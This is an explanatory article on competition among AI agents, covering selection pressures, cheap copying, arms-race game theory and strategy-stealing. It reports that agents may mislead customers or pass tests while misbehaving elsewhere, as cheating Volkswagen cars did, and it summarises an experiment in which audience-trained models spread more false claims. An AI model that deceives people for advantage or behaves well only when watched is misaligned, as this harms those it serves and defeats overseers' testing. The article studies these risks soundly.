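# Competition among AI agents and the distribution of outcomes in future societies

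## What competition among AI agents means, and which outcomes are at stake

Competition among AI agents is a contest between AI systems, usually acting for people or organisations, over things that not all of them can have, such as customers, money, computing power and political influence. Economists have long studied such contests between firms, and political scientists have studied them between states. AI adds a new kind of competitor that can bargain, buy and set prices with little supervision. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect such systems to eventually make many of society's economic and political decisions, but they disagree about what kind of society would follow and who would hold its wealth and power.

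### AI agents and their present use

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, often for a person or a firm. A system that finds a hotel, negotiates the rate and pays the bill is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a hotel is not, though the boundary is blurred. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and calls the person or group an agent acts for its "principal".

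Personal agents reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced an agent that reads its user's email, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and stops to ask before it does anything consequential. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The number of regular users may be much lower.

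OpenAI's rival product, Dots, browses the web, sends email and makes purchases through any accounts the user lets it access. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers who pay $100 a month to those who pay $20. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company credits more efficient models for the change.

Organisations are adopting AI agents unevenly. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of all respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*,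 warns against reading the survey answers as a count of all firms.

Agents can be widely used without competing widely, since an agent can book a flight without dealing with another agent. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle. They expected many more such groups, because agents that act and adapt on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a human.

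### What counts as competition

In a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offered some marks of competition rather than a definition. There has to be a search over competitors or strategies, either deliberate, as when a general plans a campaign, or blind, as in evolution through variation and selection. There has to be scarcity, so that one side's gain tends to be another's loss. Both sides must be agents of some sort, so two colliding rocks are not competing, even if the bigger one survives. Pure chance does not qualify either. Carlsmith's example is the card game War, in which the deal decides the outcome and no player is better than any other. The mark that matters most for the long run is that winning helps a competitor win again.

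Together, the marks describe a contest for scarce resources in which winning gives an agent more means to win the next contest. Two personal agents trying to book the last table at a restaurant meet most of the marks but not the final one, because getting the table today doesn't help the winner get one tomorrow. Two trading agents that reinvest their profits meet all of them, because the agent that earns more this month trades with more capital next month.

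Selection is the process by which variants that gain more resources, copies or users become a larger share of the population. No one has to intend it. Suppose two versions of an agent start with equal numbers of users, and one gains 10 percent more users each month while the other gains none. After two years the growing version has nearly ten times as many users, or about 91 percent of the total. Its share would be the same whether it grew by serving its users well or by flattering them.

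Coordination is agreement among agents to act in a way that none would choose alone. Two states may both prefer small arsenals and still build large ones, because each fears being the only one to hold back. They coordinate if they agree to a cap and keep to it. Collusion is coordination that benefits the parties at the expense of outsiders. The standard example is price fixing, where two sellers' pricing agents both keep prices high and the sellers earn more because shoppers pay more.

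Cooperation among agents is therefore desirable only in some settings. Hammond and colleagues want agents to cooperate when they share a task or draw on a common resource, but to compete in markets. They use "conflict" for any case in which agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake.

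Agents can also fail to coordinate when they have the same goal. In an experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older language model, Hammond and colleagues trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The problem involved no scarcity or rivalry, so better communication might have been enough to solve it, but communication alone may not be enough when agents' goals differ.

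### Agents, and the firms and states behind them

OpenAI and Meta compete as firms for subscribers to their products, Dots and Muse, on price and features. Competition among the agents themselves does not follow company lines. If two Muse users want the same second-hand car, two copies of one company's product may bid against each other. Constantin reports that Meta runs each user's agent on a separate virtual machine so that the agents cannot reach one another, but that would not keep them from answering the same advertisement. Agents from rival companies, meanwhile, might profit from colluding.

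The levels affect each other. A firm under pressure from rivals has reason to deploy whichever agent wins most often, and a government that fears another has reason to do the same with military systems. Still, an argument about one level does not necessarily apply to another. Hammond and colleagues point out that the best-known evolutionary account of AI risk, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, is mostly about pressure on firms and states and less about pressure on the agents.

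Much depends on who receives the gains from competition. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the work, but its purpose comes from the parents' care for the children. In the same way, AI agents could displace human workers almost everywhere and still pursue human ends, so human values need not lose the competition along with human labour. However, Carlsmith goes on to argue that good values may carry a competitive handicap of their own.

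### Competition that nobody chose

People often set up competition on purpose. Firms compete for customers in markets that legislatures create. Legislatures forbid fraud and price fixing in these markets and can rewrite the rules if they dislike the results. Elections make politicians compete for votes. Other competition emerges from uncoordinated actions that serve no coherent purpose. Guive Assadi draws this distinction in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

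Unplanned competition can produce what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which rivalry pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The term applies when the world has departed, in a large and lasting way, from the course that the actors who were dominant before the competition began would have chosen. A compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied does not count, because the parties could have reached it by bargaining. Nor does a world that merely contains competing businesses and politicians. Assadi also excludes near-term human extinction, although failures of cooperation may contribute to it, and applies the term to what uncontrolled competition could do to a civilisation that survives.

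Competition may cause the departure by changing what actors want or which kind of actor is dominant. It may also do so by producing large externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who did not choose them.

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. As those populations grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and the side with more people tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years of such conflicts, nearly everyone lived by farming.

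The early farmers who outcompeted foragers do not seem to have lived better for it, at least at first. Assadi, drawing on work by the anthropologists Clark Larsen and Patricia Lambert, writes that they were "more malnourished and more diseased" than foragers. Farming won because it fed more people per hectare, and a larger population could take land from a smaller, healthier one even when its own people were hungrier. The writer Jared Diamond called the change to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no way to decide such a thing together.

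Two parts of this account are less certain than the rest. Assadi calls the idea that territorial competition drove the change "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence, and the claim that most people would have refused farming is a judgement about a choice they never had. The example also does not show that unchosen futures are bad. Assadi deliberately leaves value out of the definition, and a world that nobody chose could turn out to be worth choosing. Many people alive today, for example, would not want the farming revolution undone.

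### Two meanings of "distribution of outcomes"

The phrase "distribution of outcomes" has two meanings in this field. The first, the range of futures, is how probability is spread over the possible kinds of future society, from very good to very bad. An evolutionary future is one part of that range. The second, the division of gains, is how people, firms and agents share income, wealth and power within a particular future.

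One can improve while the other gets worse. In the invented figures below, total income is 100 if society avoids catastrophe and zero if it does not.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Share of income going to the richest tenth otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Many rival powers | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| One dominant power | 5 percent | 90 percent |

The first two rows differ in both the risk of catastrophe and how income is shared, so a comparison has to include both. Moving from the first row to the second cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level and raises expected total income from 80 to 95, but it lowers the expected income of the other nine tenths of people from 56 to 9.5.

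### How competition could develop

Competition among AI agents could intensify. More of the economy would then pass to agents, selection among them would work faster, and people or firms that held back would lose ground to those that did not. Competition could also continue within limits. Laws might forbid certain ways of winning, as they now forbid fraud. Technology might also limit competition by creating a strong defensive advantage, meaning that resources are much easier to hold than to seize. A community that is easy to defend can keep customs that would otherwise put it at a disadvantage.

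A third possibility is that agreement replaces competition, at least where competition does the most harm. The parties would remain separate but bind themselves, or their agents, not to use certain advantages. All three possibilities are compatible with a multipolar world, in which several powers of comparable strength persist.

Finally, a single power might end the contest. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The agency could be an AI, a government or an alliance. A singleton could arise by consent or conquest, and it could still allow competition at lower levels. A world government might well keep markets, for the same reasons that national governments do.

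The line between agreement and a single power is not sharp. Assadi gives the example of the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, when it was unclear whether there was one state or many. A worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt. Assadi thinks that world government, strong coordination among many parties, and strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future, and these three conditions are the basis for a rough calculation of how probable such a future is. None of them determines how gains are divided. A singleton could pay every person an equal income or keep nearly everything for a few, and a treaty among the owners of AI agents could leave out everyone who owns none.

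## Why selection among AI agents could intensify competition

The main argument that competition among AI agents will intensify comes from evolutionary biology. It has four premises:

- AI agents differ from one another in how they behave.
- Copies and successors of an agent tend to share its traits.
- Some traits win an agent more resources, users or copies than others do.
- This selection works faster than people can notice and correct its results.

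If all four conditions hold, agents with winning traits will eventually make up most of the population, even if people would have preferred to keep some of those traits out. Competition intensifies because each new agent faces rivals that have already won earlier rounds.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave variation, inheritance and unequal success as the conditions for evolution by natural selection. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software. Most of the disagreement is about the premise about speed, which is not one of Lewontin's conditions.

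### How the argument developed

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" considers what would survive unrestrained competition among minds that can copy and edit themselves. Bostrom worried that intelligence might flourish while the things that make life worth living disappeared. A mind that gave up play and friendship could use the time and resources they require to make more copies of itself. In the extreme case, minds might stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete.

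Assadi describes milder changes, in which digital minds might evolve to focus better, enjoy their work more, or be more afraid of doing it badly. Happy and frightened workers might be equally productive, so selection for productivity alone does not determine which become common.

The economist Robin Hanson added an account of what such minds would earn. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI systems like those companies now build, and predicted that selection would make them selfish. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones. Even if it seldom uses those, it will do better when breaking the law is profitable.

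Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. This definition is so broad that an AI that takes over someone's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. Much ordinary automation fits it too, so evidence that selection favours automation is not evidence that it favours deception.

Hendrycks also finds variation, inheritance and unequal success in car designs, legal systems and musical genres. Musical genres pose no threat of takeover, so these three conditions are not enough to make something dangerous. Hendrycks argues that genres are not agents and cannot exist without people, whereas AI agents might one day exist without them. On this account, selection among AI agents is certain and only its intensity is in doubt. Selection would be intense if agents adapt quickly, there are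 many different kinds of them, and companies or states compete hard.

### Why cheap copying lowers earnings

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) works out the economics of one imagined technology, the brain emulation or "em", a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and works as that person would. Once someone has trained an em to be a good lawyer, anyone with the file and enough hardware can run as many equally good copies as they like. Good human lawyers earn high wages partly because there are few of them, and copying removes that scarcity.

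In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divided an em's wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware; a share of the training cost, which falls as the number of copies rises; and whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job.

The training cost per copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows. In an invented example, hardware costs $2 an hour for each copy, training costs $1 million, and each copy works 10,000 hours. A single copy would have to earn $102 an hour to cover its costs, but with a thousand copies, each would have to earn only $2.10. Anyone who charges much more than that gives competitors a reason to run more copies.

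Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once there were about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful modifications to their minds. Most of the extra pay for talent would also disappear, since the most talented emulation would be as easy to copy as any other.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a separate reason to expect low wages, including for human workers. If the supply of labour grows much faster than the supply of machines, buildings and railways, each added worker has less to work with and adds less to output. The argument depends on these assets being harder to multiply than the computers that run AI.

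The fall in wages also depends on assumptions about the ems, including that enough of them are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Hanson states both in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a 2016 review on Econlib.

Current AI agents can be copied whether or not they are willing. Competition between suppliers is less certain. An agent's earnings go to its owner, and a company with the only good model could limit the number of copies and charge far more than they cost to run. Prices will approach running costs only if several suppliers have models of similar quality and do not collude. Governments could also restrict copying, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and intrusive surveillance, because any place that allowed cheap copies would have an advantage over places that did not.

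Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. That forecast now looks wrong, since AI agents built on language models are already at work and brain emulations do not exist. His reasoning about wages still applies, because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy.

Low earnings matter for selection because they leave little room for restraint. A business that keeps 30 cents of every dollar as profit can spend 5 cents on extra safety checks and still do well, but one that keeps 3 cents would lose money. Hanson made the general point to io9 that in a more competitive economy, small gains in efficiency displace more of what people did before.

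### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that some agents are restrained, in that they never mislead a customer, while others mislead customers whenever it pays. In each generation, meaning each round of copying and replacement, the unrestrained agents grow by a factor of 1 + *s* relative to the restrained ones. The odds, which are the number of unrestrained agents divided by the number of restrained ones, rise by the same factor each time:

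odds after *n* generations = starting odds × (1 + *s*)ⁿ

If unrestrained agents start as 1 percent of the population, they are outnumbered 99 to 1. They reach half of the population when (1 + *s*)ⁿ equals 99, which takes *n* = ln 99 / ln(1 + *s*) generations.

| Advantage per generation (*s*) | Generations from 1% to 50% | Generations from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 462 | about 924 |
| 10% | about 48 | about 96 |

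These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real agents. The number of years the process takes depends on the length of a generation. With one generation a month, unrestrained agents grow from 1 percent to half in four years if their advantage is 10 percent, and in more than 38 years if it is 1 percent. With one generation a week, the same changes take about eleven months and nearly nine years.

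If customers, courts or developers penalize unrestrained agents, reducing their relative growth by *p*, the factor becomes 1 + *s* − *p*, and a penalty larger than *s* makes their share of the population shrink instead of grow. With an advantage of 10 percent and a penalty of 15 percent, the factor is 0.95, and unrestrained agents fall from half of the population to 1 percent in about 90 generations.

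Penalties usually reach only the agents that get caught. If a caught agent loses 50 percentage points of growth, inspectors have to catch more than one unrestrained agent in five each generation to cancel an advantage of 10 percent. A trait that helps an agent both win and avoid detection is therefore much harder to remove than one that only helps it win.

### How much agents vary and what they pass on

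Selection needs differences to work on. In the model above, if unrestrained agents make up a share *x* of the population, their share grows in one generation by

*s* *x*(1 − *x*) / (1 + *s* *x*)

With *s* at 10 percent, the gain is 2.4 percentage points when unrestrained agents are half the population, but only 0.1 points when they are 1 percent of it. If all agents are alike, the gain is zero.

Many current agents are alike in important ways because most run on a few base models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular uses. Millions of people may have personal agents that are all copies of one company's product. Selection among three or four base models is also crude. One might disappear because its owner ran out of money, regardless of how well it behaved.

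Agents vary more than the base models they run on. They have different instructions, memories, tools and permissions, and some have had extra training for a particular job. Hendrycks's two companies could have bought the same model and differed only in a line of instructions. Such variations can spread quickly, because one firm can copy another's instructions in an afternoon, but a developer may also be able to override them quickly.

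Selection can also reduce the variety it depends on. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for faster and more reliable rivals, above all Google's Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome, which left the market with less variety. Uniformity among AI agents carries a separate danger, because a flaw in a shared base model can affect every agent built on it at once, without any selection.

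The premise about inheritance is easier to accept. Software can be copied exactly, and developers build new models with the data, designs and sometimes the outputs of old ones. But exact copying preserves good traits as well as bad ones. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems could hold their values fixed for a very long time. They need not age or die, error correction can protect their data, and their owners could reset them to an earlier state if their goals began to drift. Because software has few of the copying errors that partly explain variation in living things, most new variation among agents has to come from deliberate changes by humans or AIs.

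### Breeding or wild selection

If people decide which changes to make to AI agents, selection among them looks more like breeding than natural selection. Developers choose which models to train, release and retire, and customers choose which ones to pay for. They can reject a dangerous agent however capable it is, just as a farmer can choose not to breed from a strong but dangerous bull.

Caplan made a similar point about ems in another Econlib post (2016), arguing that employers would want copies of the most "robot-like" people, who work hard, ask for little and do not complain. If he is right, selection would make agents more docile, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. Hanson also expects the most successful ems to be conscientious and agreeable. The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further, arguing that competition leads to cooperation.

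Hendrycks replies that AI developers are not free to choose which agents to select. When a company picks the most competitive agent because its rivals are doing the same, competitive pressure determines the choice. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

That goes too far, because buyers often have their own good reasons to reject harmful agents. A firm will not keep an agent that steals from it, even if many rivals use the same one. The reply is much stronger where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. An agent can obey a shop perfectly and still mislead the shop's customers, so the docility that Caplan expects would not protect them.

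Buyers can also reward the wrong trait by mistake because they judge agents by what they can see. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Hendrycks expects this to favour agents that tell people what they want to hear.

### Training models to win customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience decides which messages a model learns from. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for destructive competition. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

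For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played twenty customers, voters or readers with different biographies, who each explained what they thought of the messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message that the majority chose. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

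Finally, El and Zou had each trained model compete against its original version on the new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50 percent, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
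| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often small. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

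The percentage increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 percent, from about nine pitches to thirteen.

In two rows of the table, winning and harm did not rise together. Llama won more readers on social media while its disinformation fell. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly sold better, so part of the increase in harm may come from retraining itself rather than from learning what wins.

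The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles, the trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Training also made the sales pitches more persuasive to people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 520 times, or 56.2 percent, close to the result with simulated customers. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they did not buy the product, so they could not learn from using it that a claim was false. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

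If every preference in the human test produced one copy, the trained model would have an advantage of 28 percent per generation and would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 18 generations. But this is the advantage of the whole model, and GPT-4o detected no misrepresentation in about 97 percent of its pitches, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the advantage, if any, came from the false claims. They may have spread along with honest improvements in style, as a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

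A developer can remove false claims with little loss of sales if they merely accompany better writing. But if the claims themselves attract buyers, removing them reduces sales, and a rival may keep using them. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, though they warn that no set of checks will catch every kind.

### Whether correction can keep up

Developers already block some harmful selection. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on their election task, the company's system rejected the job. They met no such barrier for their sales or social media tasks. Such refusals are very effective for models that only their developer can train, but they do not stop people from training open models, as El and Zou's experiment shows.

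Correcting misbehaviour also depends on detecting it. Hendrycks compares AI testing to the emissions tests that Volkswagen cheated, using cars that recognised the test and ran more cleanly during it than on the road. A capable agent might likewise behave well whenever it recognises a test. Tests would then remove only the agents that hid their misbehaviour poorly, and the detection rate would fall as penalties became more necessary.

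Recent history gives some reason to doubt that selection will determine the outcome, since societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. One explanation is that technology has changed too fast for selection to eliminate such practices, because a practice that gives an advantage under one technology may be useless under the next.

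The same may be true of AI agents. The calculation with 462 generations assumes that a trait keeps the same advantage throughout, which is hard to believe while developers keep replacing their models. An advantage of 10 percent needs far fewer generations, so rapid change protects much less against large advantages than against small ones.

Assadi doubts that the modern freedom from selection will last. It depends partly on wealth, since people who live far above subsistence can keep customs that bring no economic benefit. If economic growth reaches a limit and population does not, that wealth could disappear. This may be far off for humans, but cheap copying could bring AI agents to the same point much sooner. Agents that earn barely more than they cost to run could afford almost no restraint in how they compete, even while the people around them were still rich.

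## How competition can waste resources and penalise good values

Competition that leaves AI agents little room for restraint can do two kinds of damage, which Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse. It can be negative-sum, wasting resources and leaving every participant worse off than under some available alternative. It can also handicap good values, so that agents who hold them lose ground to agents who don't, even if nobody wastes anything. An agreement among the competitors can end the waste, since they all want it to end, but may not remove the handicap, since those who benefit from it have no reason to give it up.

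Carlsmith gives examples of good values, including consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, but does not define the term. None of these is the same as power, so an agent may be able to gain power by giving them up.

### Waste that every competitor would like to end

An arms race shows how competition can waste resources. Suppose two states each have a budget of 100 and can build a small arsenal for 10 or a large one for 30. Equal arsenals cancel out, but if only one state builds a large arsenal, it can extort 40 from the other. The table shows what each state has left.

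| | B builds a small arsenal | B builds a large arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| A builds a small arsenal | A 90, B 90 | A 50, B 110 |
| A builds a large arsenal | A 110, B 50 | A 70, B 70 |

A gains 20 by choosing the large arsenal whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore choose it and end up with 70, although they could have had 90 each if neither had chosen it.

A treaty can fix this if states expect to lose by cheating. If the fine for a secret large arsenal is 50, inspectors have to catch more than two cheats in five for the expected fine to outweigh the gain of 20. Both states have good reason to pay for the inspectors, since each does better when both obey the treaty.

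Now suppose that B's rulers love weapons, so a large arsenal is worth an extra 50 to them. They get 120 when both arsenals are large and 90 when both are small. A cap would leave them 30 worse off and A only 20 better off, so A cannot compensate them enough to accept it. If the extra pleasure were worth 25, they would lose only 5 from the cap, and A could easily compensate them. Enjoying the contest itself prevents agreement only when the side that enjoys it would lose more from a cap than the other side would gain.

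Some competition falls between these cases. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of firms that can treat their workers well because shoppers don't compare prices closely. If AI tools made every shopper respond to small price differences, those firms would have to treat their workers less well, and many workers would lose a lot so that shoppers could save a little. Because shoppers would benefit, they might not vote to stop it.

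AI Impacts also notes that AI could reduce some waste. Rivals have more reason to race when they are unsure who will win, so better information about who is ahead could make an arms race less intense. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

### A race to settle space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how a race to colonise space might unfold without property rights. Colonists settle an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" that can found new colonies. Many seeds perish on the way. An empty oasis belongs to whoever reaches it first.

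At the very front of the wave, where every oasis ahead is still empty, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

*G* = *N* / *A*

where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number it has to launch for one to survive. Imagine a patient colony that launches 1,000 cheap, slow seeds, of which one in 100 survives. It founds ten new colonies. A hasty colony spends the same resources on 200 fast seeds, of which one in 200 survives, and founds only one. The hasty line does not grow in number, but it reaches each new oasis first.

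As long as frontier colonies each found more than one new colony, some can give up the extra colonies to spread faster and pull ahead. This continues until *G*, the number of new colonies each one founds, falls to 1. Frontier colonies then grow enormously and use almost all their resources on seeds that die. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

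Carlsmith cites this race as a case of negative-sum competition, in which all the parties would prefer to go slower. This description fits the start of the race better than the end, because in Hanson's model selection acts on what the colonists want, and those at the front come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. The first colonists might welcome a treaty to slow down, but their distant descendants at the frontier would see no benefit in it, so any agreement would have to come early. In later work on the space frontier, Hanson (2008) similarly argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

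The model applies only if colonists' values vary or mutate, colonies act independently, and selection has enough time to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions how much selection there would be. Hanson's colonists spread in short hops over many generations. If probes can cross very long distances in one jump, there are few generations and much less opportunity for selection. AI systems that can copy their goals without error would weaken selection further.

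Carlsmith complains that Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) does not distinguish well enough between competition that wastes resources and competition that penalises good values. Alexander's examples include arms races and a story about rats on a crowded island, where rats that give up art to search for food gradually replace the artists. Two states can end an arms race by treaty because both want to spend less, but the rats can agree to keep some time for art only if the ones that gave it up still miss it.

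### Why good values might not be a handicap

The argument that good values are not a handicap in competition rests on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption (*The strategy-stealing assumption*, 2019). It applies to people competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

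Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, there are 100 equal competitors. Each can expect 1 percent of the influence over the future, so people together can expect 99 percent. Christiano takes this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor.

The assumption is plausible because most ways of getting rich do not depend on what the money is for. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and spend the profits differently. Strategies that rely on allies are harder to copy. A group that trades only with those who share its values will do well only if those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the other way round.

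Christiano doubts that the assumption is strictly true but thinks it is close enough to the truth to reason from. He lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which overlap with Carlsmith's.

### How the assumption could fail

Carlsmith worries most about agents that want to grow and consume resources for their own sake, which he calls "locusts" in the talk. An agent that wants paperclips would not burn an entire galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster, because it needs material to make paperclips. A locust would, and it would have no reason to join an agreement against burning galaxies because it wants to burn them.

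The damage done by locusts, agents that consume resources as fast as they can, depends partly on physics that nobody yet knows. If they travelled 1 percent faster than their rivals, they would be 100 million light-years ahead after a journey of 10 billion light-years. Patient agents might keep up by burning resources just as fast during the race. They could then use what remained for the things they care about, but they would have lost much of what they passed through. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that territory in space will be easier to defend than to seize, and so expected unchecked locusts to destroy only about 20 percent of the future's value.

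Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to imagine a perfect competitor and then observe that it wins. No such agent exists today, and competition may never produce one. Milder versions are easier to imagine. For example, an agent that wants money for some other purpose may start to want it for its own sake, and may earn more as a result. Selection could favour each small step in that direction.

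Moral limits on tactics are a more familiar handicap, as in Hendrycks's example of an agent that never breaks the law. The most effective strategy might even involve suffering or tyranny. Carlsmith argues that the success of free societies over dictatorships is limited reassurance, because about a hundred years of evidence is a small sample of the political systems that could exist.

Threats are especially hard to copy. In Christiano's example, 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority cannot make the same threat, because it already has nearly everything and would lose it if the world were destroyed. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

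An AI that serves people also has to keep them alive, while a rival that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano points out that machines have weaknesses too, because they rely on complicated infrastructure, so this difference could favour either side. An AI that does whatever a particular person wants has an extra weakness, since a rival can attack it by changing that person's mind. People could avoid manipulation by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would accept such a life.

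Some values may be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that people might find it easier to accept a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than a subtle mixture of ordinary human concerns. Supporters of the simple creed could then win by persuasion, a strategy that supporters of the subtle mixture could not copy.

Agents that take time to reflect can also be at a disadvantage. In a race to launch space probes, those who want to think first would start later. Carlsmith suggests that less careful agents may win even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, an agent may use a strategy that causes suffering because it never considers whether it objects to that suffering.

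People do not devote all their resources to the distant future. Christiano considers an AI that holds 1 percent of resources and invests all of them in long-run influence, while people invest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest on living. The AI then accounts for about 9 percent of the total investment. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage, and suggests that the majority could recover the lost share by taxing savers.

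Even people who want to copy a rival's strategy may not be able to. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that people may fail to understand an unaligned AI's strategy if it is complex or subtle. An AI that defers to its users' judgement would then make the same mistakes they do.

These failures do not always favour agents with bad values. An agent with terrible goals may also refuse to lie, or may have vulnerable creatures of its own to protect. Christiano notes that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority directly instead of copying it. The handicaps matter most when good values are not already in a strong position, or when nobody can agree on what to stop.

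### The separate cost of aligning an AI

The difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the intended goal is separate from these handicaps, and Christiano considers it the most important of the ways he lists that the assumption could fail. If developers can build a very capable AI whose goal is to make paperclips but cannot build one that pursues what people want, people cannot copy the paperclip-maker's strategy, however rich they are.

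Carlsmith imagines that researchers have solved the alignment problem and asks what problems remain. Suppose an agent that reliably does what its owner wants costs 5 percent more to build. Better research might reduce that extra cost to zero. But if the owner also wants the agent to refuse to pay bribes, and the firm loses 5 percent of its contracts as a result, alignment research cannot remove that loss, because a better-aligned agent refuses more reliably. Only a change in the rules of competition can help, such as a law that punishes rivals who pay bribes.

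### Competition as a source of values

Beren Millidge thinks the usual argument that competition destroys values leaves out where values came from. In a December 2025 talk, published in 2026, Millidge points out that humans evolved under severe competition, and argues that if such competition always destroyed the things people value, people would not value them in the first place.

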